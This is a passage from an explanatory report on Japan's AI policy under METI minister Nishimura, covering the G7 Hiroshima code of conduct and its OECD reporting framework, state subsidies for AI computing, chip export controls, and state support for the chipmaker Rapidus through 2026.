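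Other principles cover safety research, technical standards, watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated content, and the use of AI for problems such as climate change and disease. The eleventh is to put suitable controls on the data that goes into a system and to protect personal data and intellectual property.

That eleventh principle, which was not among the ten in the September draft, covers privacy and copyright. These were two of Nishimura's three concerns, though many governments shared them. The G7 also strengthened the draft by adding incident reporting, but it loosened the wording elsewhere. Developers now need to use authentication tools such as watermarks only "where technically feasible", and adopt international standards only "where appropriate".

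The principles set no level of danger at which a developer must stop or delay a release. They leave that judgement to the company, and the G7 attached no penalty for getting it wrong.

### Reporting under the code

In December 2023, the ministers promised to propose a way to monitor whether developers followed the code. They agreed in March 2024, under Italy's presidency, to discuss how to check compliance, according to Jiji Press' *G7、「広島プロセス」推進 半導体確保へ作業部会* (2024). The OECD then developed a questionnaire, which 20 organisations in ten countries tried out that summer, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American non-profit CAIDP. The OECD launched the questionnaire on 7 February 2025 and publishes the answers online.

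Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025 and another 31 between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026). Some organisations may be counted in both figures, because the OECD invites participants to update their reports every year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among those that reported in the first round.

The 2026 reports use a second version of the questionnaire, launched in Paris on 28 May. It has separate questions for companies that build models, those that build applications and those that use them. It also combines tick-boxes with written answers to make the reports easier to compare.

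More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it by the launch, according to the OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Google, Anthropic and Meta were not on the list. Organisations can report at any time without having pledged in May, so the list does not show that Google and Anthropic have abandoned the process. The deadline for the OECD's next analysis is 15 January 2027.

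Governments outside the G7 can support the process through its Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. Senior officials from about 40 countries and regions, including the G7, attended the group's first in-person meeting in Tokyo in February 2025, according to MIC, which chaired it. At the meeting, participants started a partners' community for companies and international organisations.

### Has the code changed what companies do?

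There is little evidence that the code has made organisations more careful. Reporting began more than a year after the G7 issued it, so the reports provide no baseline from before the code. Organisations also choose whether to take part, and a company with good safeguards has more reason to publish them. Even if those that report were more careful than those that don't, they might have been more careful already.

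Participants described several internal benefits of reporting, according to MIC's *Reporting Framework*. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution, likewise concluded that companies benefited internally and externally from documenting their practices. This is plausible, because a company that has to describe how it handles incidents may discover that nobody is responsible for them, but better documentation is only indirect evidence of safer AI.

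Where companies did improve, EU law may have been the cause. In the first round, they emphasised European legislation as an influence on how they govern AI (Hersey, *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, 2025). CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the second questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found that 80 percent of the questions covered matters also in the EU rules, and that 58 percent of those, or a little under half of all the questions, matched strongly or partially, according to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026).

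The overlap is a practical success for interoperability, since a company can use evidence it gathered for European regulators in its Hiroshima report. The report may therefore describe what the company already had to do by law. However, the OECD warns that taking part in the Hiroshima reporting does not count as compliance with other frameworks.

The main weakness of voluntary reporting is that a company can describe itself generously, leave out its problems or not report at all. Hersey reported that the OECD's own analysis found wide variation among the first reports, partly because the questionnaire had so little structure. If a report doesn't mention a safeguard, readers may not know whether the company lacks it or just didn't write about it.

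Supporters reply that flexibility brings in very different kinds of organisation, and that publishing the answers gives those organisations a commercial reason to do well. Salesforce, an American software company, made this case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. It also argued that a shared format reduces the fragmentation of AI governance. The commercial argument is stronger for companies like Salesforce, whose business customers can read a report before signing a contract, than for providers of free chatbots, whose users are unlikely to read one.

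The reports can still reveal gaps. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), 26 of the 31 organisations that reported that year build or use AI agents. Twenty of them described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. These are the organisations' own accounts, but customers and regulators can use them to decide what to ask.

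Such accounts are still difficult to compare, and the G7 has returned to this problem, which it left open at Takasaki. At their Paris meeting on 29 May 2026, the ministers welcomed the new questionnaire and said France would begin talks on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* (2026).

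## What did Nishimura's ministry do to build chips and computing for AI?

Under Nishimura, METI subsidised computing for AI, reserved part of a public supercomputer for training language models, and helped pay for new chip factories. It also began requiring licences for exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. In 2023 it awarded only about 12 billion yen for AI computing, to two companies. Nishimura's successor, Ken Saito, awarded more than nine times as much in spring 2024. METI has committed far more to Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker that had not started commercial production as of December 2026.

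### Why Japan wanted its own capacity

On 7 July 2023, Nishimura said that Japan needed its own infrastructure and capacity for generative AI to keep innovating and to protect its economic security, according to METI. Economic security means not losing foreign goods and services that the country depends on. On 29 August, he added that the technology "significantly affects the future growth of the Japanese economy," METI recorded. He wanted public money to support AI innovation, which he thought rules should not hold back.

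Security is a stronger reason than growth to build models in Japan, because a Japanese company can also become more productive with an American model. METI made the security argument at greater length in *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), which it published four months after Nishimura left. Companies with bases in Japan had only about 30 percent of the domestic market for basic cloud services, which rent out computing power and storage over the internet. METI feared that Japan might come to rely completely on other countries' clouds, even for critical information, and that any limit on the supply of generative AI could do enormous damage.

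For example, a hospital that uses a foreign AI service to summarise patients' records could lose access to the service because of a contract dispute or a new export rule abroad. Running a model in a Japanese data centre would give the hospital an alternative, but Japan had little capacity for this in 2023.

### The shortage in mid-2023

In a Reuters interview in July 2023, Hideki Murai, the LDP lawmaker who headed the government's AI strategy team, said of computing power, "We feel a real sense of crisis about that." The Japan Times, which carried the interview, reported that some 3,000 companies had access to a supercomputer offering 0.8 exaflops (800 million billion calculations per second). The machine, ABCI, belonged to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute under METI.

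AIST had opened ABCI in 2018, long before ChatGPT. If all 3,000 companies had used it at once, each would have had slightly less computing power than a single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time. Training a large language model can take hundreds or thousands of such chips for weeks, so one such project could have crowded out many smaller ones.

### How the computing subsidies worked

METI paid for new chip and computing capacity under the Economic Security Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2022, three months before Nishimura took office. The Act lets the government designate products the country depends on and subsidise companies that secure their supply. The government designated chips and cloud programs in December 2022.

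A company files a plan, for instance to fill a data centre with AI chips. If METI approves the plan, the state pays part of the cost and the company pays the rest. The company must then let a wide range of outside developers use the machines, though it can charge them.

Sakura Internet, a cloud company based in Osaka, won up to 6.8 billion yen on 16 June 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023). A personal web diary, *日記2023-06-16* (2023), contains a post apparently by someone at the company. The writer put the investment at 13.5 billion yen, including 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and said the state would pay half, which fits the award. The writer also hoped that Japan's light regulation of AI would attract foreign start-ups.

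On 7 July Nishimura announced about 5.3 billion yen for an AI supercomputer at SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group. He said it would benefit outside businesses and researchers as well as SoftBank.

On 14 April, Nishimura had used the same two arguments, competitiveness and economic security, to support quantum computing. According to METI, the University of Tokyo would receive about 4.2 billion yen to give companies and students access to an advanced quantum computer. Developers do not train systems like ChatGPT on quantum computers, so this award was part of his wider computing policy and did not ease the shortage Murai described.

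| Date | Recipient | Maximum or approximate subsidy | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | University of Tokyo (quantum computing) | 4.2 billion yen | Nishimura |
| 16 June 2023 | Sakura Internet | 6.8 billion yen | Nishimura |
| 7 July 2023 | SoftBank | 5.3 billion yen | Nishimura |
| April 2024 | Five projects, including a second Sakura award | 72.5 billion yen | Saito |
| May 2024 | SoftBank, second award | 42.1 billion yen | Saito |

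### ABCI and the meeting with Nvidia

Data centres take time to build, so METI also let developers use part of ABCI, a machine it already had. AIST invited companies to propose large language models to train on it. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, won the first round. On 29 August 2023 Nishimura opened a second, which offered exclusive use of 10 to 25 percent of ABCI's capacity, or at most 0.2 exaflops, from early October. He described the calls for proposals as something METI could do immediately, and said the government was considering a "drastic expansion" of ABCI.

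In September 2023, Preferred Networks released PLaMo-13B, a language model trained on ABCI. It had 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. Size is a crude measure of quality, but the gap suggests how far behind Japanese developers were.

On 5 December, nine days before he resigned, Nishimura announced that Preferred Networks had also won a contract to develop AI computing that uses less electricity. According to METI, the work would cover more efficient chips, water cooling and better ways of assigning tasks to machines. The money came from METI's "post-5G" research programme, which began before Nishimura became minister.

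Nishimura met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, on the same day, for the second time in a few weeks. Japan needed Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to train AI. Nishimura said Huang had repeated his assurance that Nvidia would respond appropriately to Japan's requests for GPUs. Huang also spoke of setting up a research base in Japan, investing in start-ups and training people.

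Nishimura told Huang that Japan planned to spend 190 billion yen from a supplementary budget on expanding ABCI, developing models and adding computing resources. He also proposed closer cooperation between Nvidia and AIST. The planned sum was about sixteen times that summer's two AI computing awards combined. This was the largest increase of his term, but it came at the end, so his successors had to spend most of the money.

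Nishimura did not tell reporters how many chips Nvidia would deliver or when. Huang's assurance was a useful sign of goodwill, but without those details Japan could not have held Nvidia to it.

### Chip factories and export controls

METI was already subsidising chip factories when Nishimura took office. In June 2022, under his predecessor Koichi Hagiuda, it approved up to 476 billion yen for a plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, led by the Taiwanese company TSMC. The plant started commercial production in late 2024 and makes older types of chip, mainly for cars and cameras. During Nishimura's term, METI approved two subsidies for the American memory maker Micron in Hiroshima, of about 46.5 billion yen in September 2022 and up to 192 billion yen in October 2023. AI systems need large amounts of fast memory, so the Micron subsidies were more relevant to AI than the Kumamoto one.

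Rapidus was the most ambitious project. Its eight founding shareholders, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, set it up on 10 August 2022, the day Nishimura took office, so the preparations dated from Hagiuda's time. Rapidus aims to make 2-nanometre chips, among the most advanced on the market, and in December 2022 it agreed to develop them with IBM. The Government of Japan (2024) described such chips as indispensable to generative AI and self-driving cars.

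METI awarded Rapidus 70 billion yen in November 2022 and another 260 billion in April 2023. Before attending the ground-breaking ceremony for Rapidus's factory in Hokkaido on 1 September 2023, Nishimura said that making the company's chips in Japan was extremely important for economic security. He also expected Rapidus to supply "like-minded countries and regions".

While funding chip factories at home, METI also restricted exports of the machines used in them. On 31 March 2023 Nishimura announced licence requirements for exports of 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, which took effect on 23 July. Exporters to 42 countries and regions could use a simpler procedure, but China was not among them. The United States had imposed its own controls in October 2022 and had pressed Japan and the Netherlands to follow. Nishimura said the rules were not aimed at any particular country, but China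 protested against them.

These export rules are legally binding and apply before a sale, while on AI Nishimura argued against imposing uniform controls in advance. The two positions are compatible, because the rules cover a short list of machines and he had not opposed every specific restriction. The rules had a security rationale, but they put Japanese equipment makers at risk of losing sales in China.

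### Computing since 2023

Saito continued the computing subsidies on a much larger scale. In April 2024 METI approved up to 72.5 billion yen for five projects. Sakura Internet could receive 50.1 billion yen of this and the telecommunications company KDDI about 10.2 billion, with three smaller projects sharing the rest. METI also planned a study group in which the five winners and AIST would identify the technical problems they had to solve next.

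In May SoftBank won up to 42.1 billion yen more. In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024), Saito said this should bring Japan to its target of 60 exaflops by the end of fiscal 2027 (March 2028). A METI advisory council had set the target in 2023, during Nishimura's term.

AIST also expanded its public supercomputer, opening ABCI 3.0 in January 2025 with more than 6,000 Nvidia chips. Its peak of about 6.2 exaflops is more than seven times the computing power the 3,000 companies shared in 2023.

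Even so, Japan remains far behind the United States. Its 2028 target for all subsidised computing is 60 exaflops, which by the usual measure for AI training equals roughly 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. xAI, an American AI company, was already running about 100,000 of them at a single site in Memphis in 2024. The leading AI models of late 2026 come from American and Chinese companies, and no Japanese developer is close to them.

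Sakura Internet has come closer to what METI wanted on cloud services. In November 2023, the Digital Agency chose it as a possible host for government systems, on condition that it met all 305 technical requirements by March 2026. That month, the company announced that the agency had selected its service (SAKURA internet, 2026). Ministries can now keep sensitive data with a Japanese provider, which serves economic security even if Japan never produces a leading model.

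### Rapidus since 2023

Rapidus printed its first 2-nanometre circuits in July 2025. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not say how many of the chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). Shilov (2026) reported in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* that the company then had trouble turning working transistors into working memory cells, which every advanced processor needs.

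On 3 December 2026 Rapidus said it would delay some of its most advanced chips, meant for AI data centres, to the fiscal year ending in March 2029, or later. A spokesman said potential customers were demanding more because AI was developing so quickly, according to *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of a Reuters report. Rapidus still plans to start making simpler chips for cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028.

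The delay therefore affects the part of the project that matters most for generative AI. Drawing on a Nikkei report, Faisal (2026) explained in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* that the delay also affects the company's finances, because large orders will probably be for the AI chips. Faisal also reported that TSMC had already been supplying Apple with large volumes of 2-nanometre chips since that summer.

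State support for the chipmaker Rapidus has risen steeply. METI added 631.5 billion yen in April 2026, bringing the total since fiscal 2022 to as much as 2.454 trillion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Research and development aid made up 2.354 trillion yen of this, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). The 330 billion yen that METI awarded under Nishimura was about a seventh of the research and development aid.

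METI was considering another 300 billion yen in aid for Rapidus in August, according to Adnkronos' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026). In October it disclosed plans to buy another 400 billion yen of the company's shares by fiscal 2029, on top of 250 billion already decided, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). If all of this goes ahead, the state will have put in about 3.3 trillion yen.

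### The dispute over the subsidies

The strongest doubts about Rapidus concern demand. In July 2026 the company had about 60 potential customers, but none had committed to a large order, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). A chip factory has enormous fixed costs and needs large orders to cover them. Customers can also go to TSMC, which has spent decades improving its methods. Rapidus offers fast delivery and small batches to companies that want an alternative to Taiwan, but those companies now have to wait longer for its AI chips.

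METI replies that private investors believe in the project. By February 2026, 32 companies had invested 167.6 billion yen in Rapidus, more than the 130 billion that METI had expected, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). The investment is evidence of confidence, since the companies could lose their money. But the sum is about a fourteenth of the state's research aid and a sixth of the roughly 1 trillion yen in private equity that Rapidus needs, according to Argus Media. Rapidus also needs more than 2 trillion yen in other private financing. METI expects its own share purchases to make banks more willing to lend.

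Ryosei Akazawa, the minister responsible in 2026, has called Rapidus a national project "that cannot afford to fail" and said METI would monitor its progress with outside experts. If the government has already ruled out failure, that monitoring is weaker, because the experts' warnings may lead to more subsidies and the company has less to fear from missing a target. In October, Faisal reported, Akazawa said the state was ready to support Rapidus until it could pay its own way.

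The computing subsidies cost much less, and the winning companies pay a share, which gives them a reason to build only what they can rent out. Other countries may still object. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy, classed Sakura's 2023 award as "certainly harmful", its rating for measures that discriminate against foreign businesses. METI would answer that the scheme's purpose is to reduce reliance on foreign cloud companies.

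Dependence on Nvidia is harder to reduce. A Japanese data centre protects a hospital if a foreign cloud company withdraws its service, but offers much less protection if Nvidia cannot deliver new chips or the United States restricts their export. Both Sakura's 2023 expansion and ABCI 3.0 relied on Nvidia. Nishimura's short-term answer was to secure supply from Huang. In the longer term, Preferred Networks designs its own AI processors, and Rapidus could manufacture such chips in Japan. That would require Japanese designers to compete with Nvidia's chips and software, and Rapidus to deliver the advanced chips it has just postponed.
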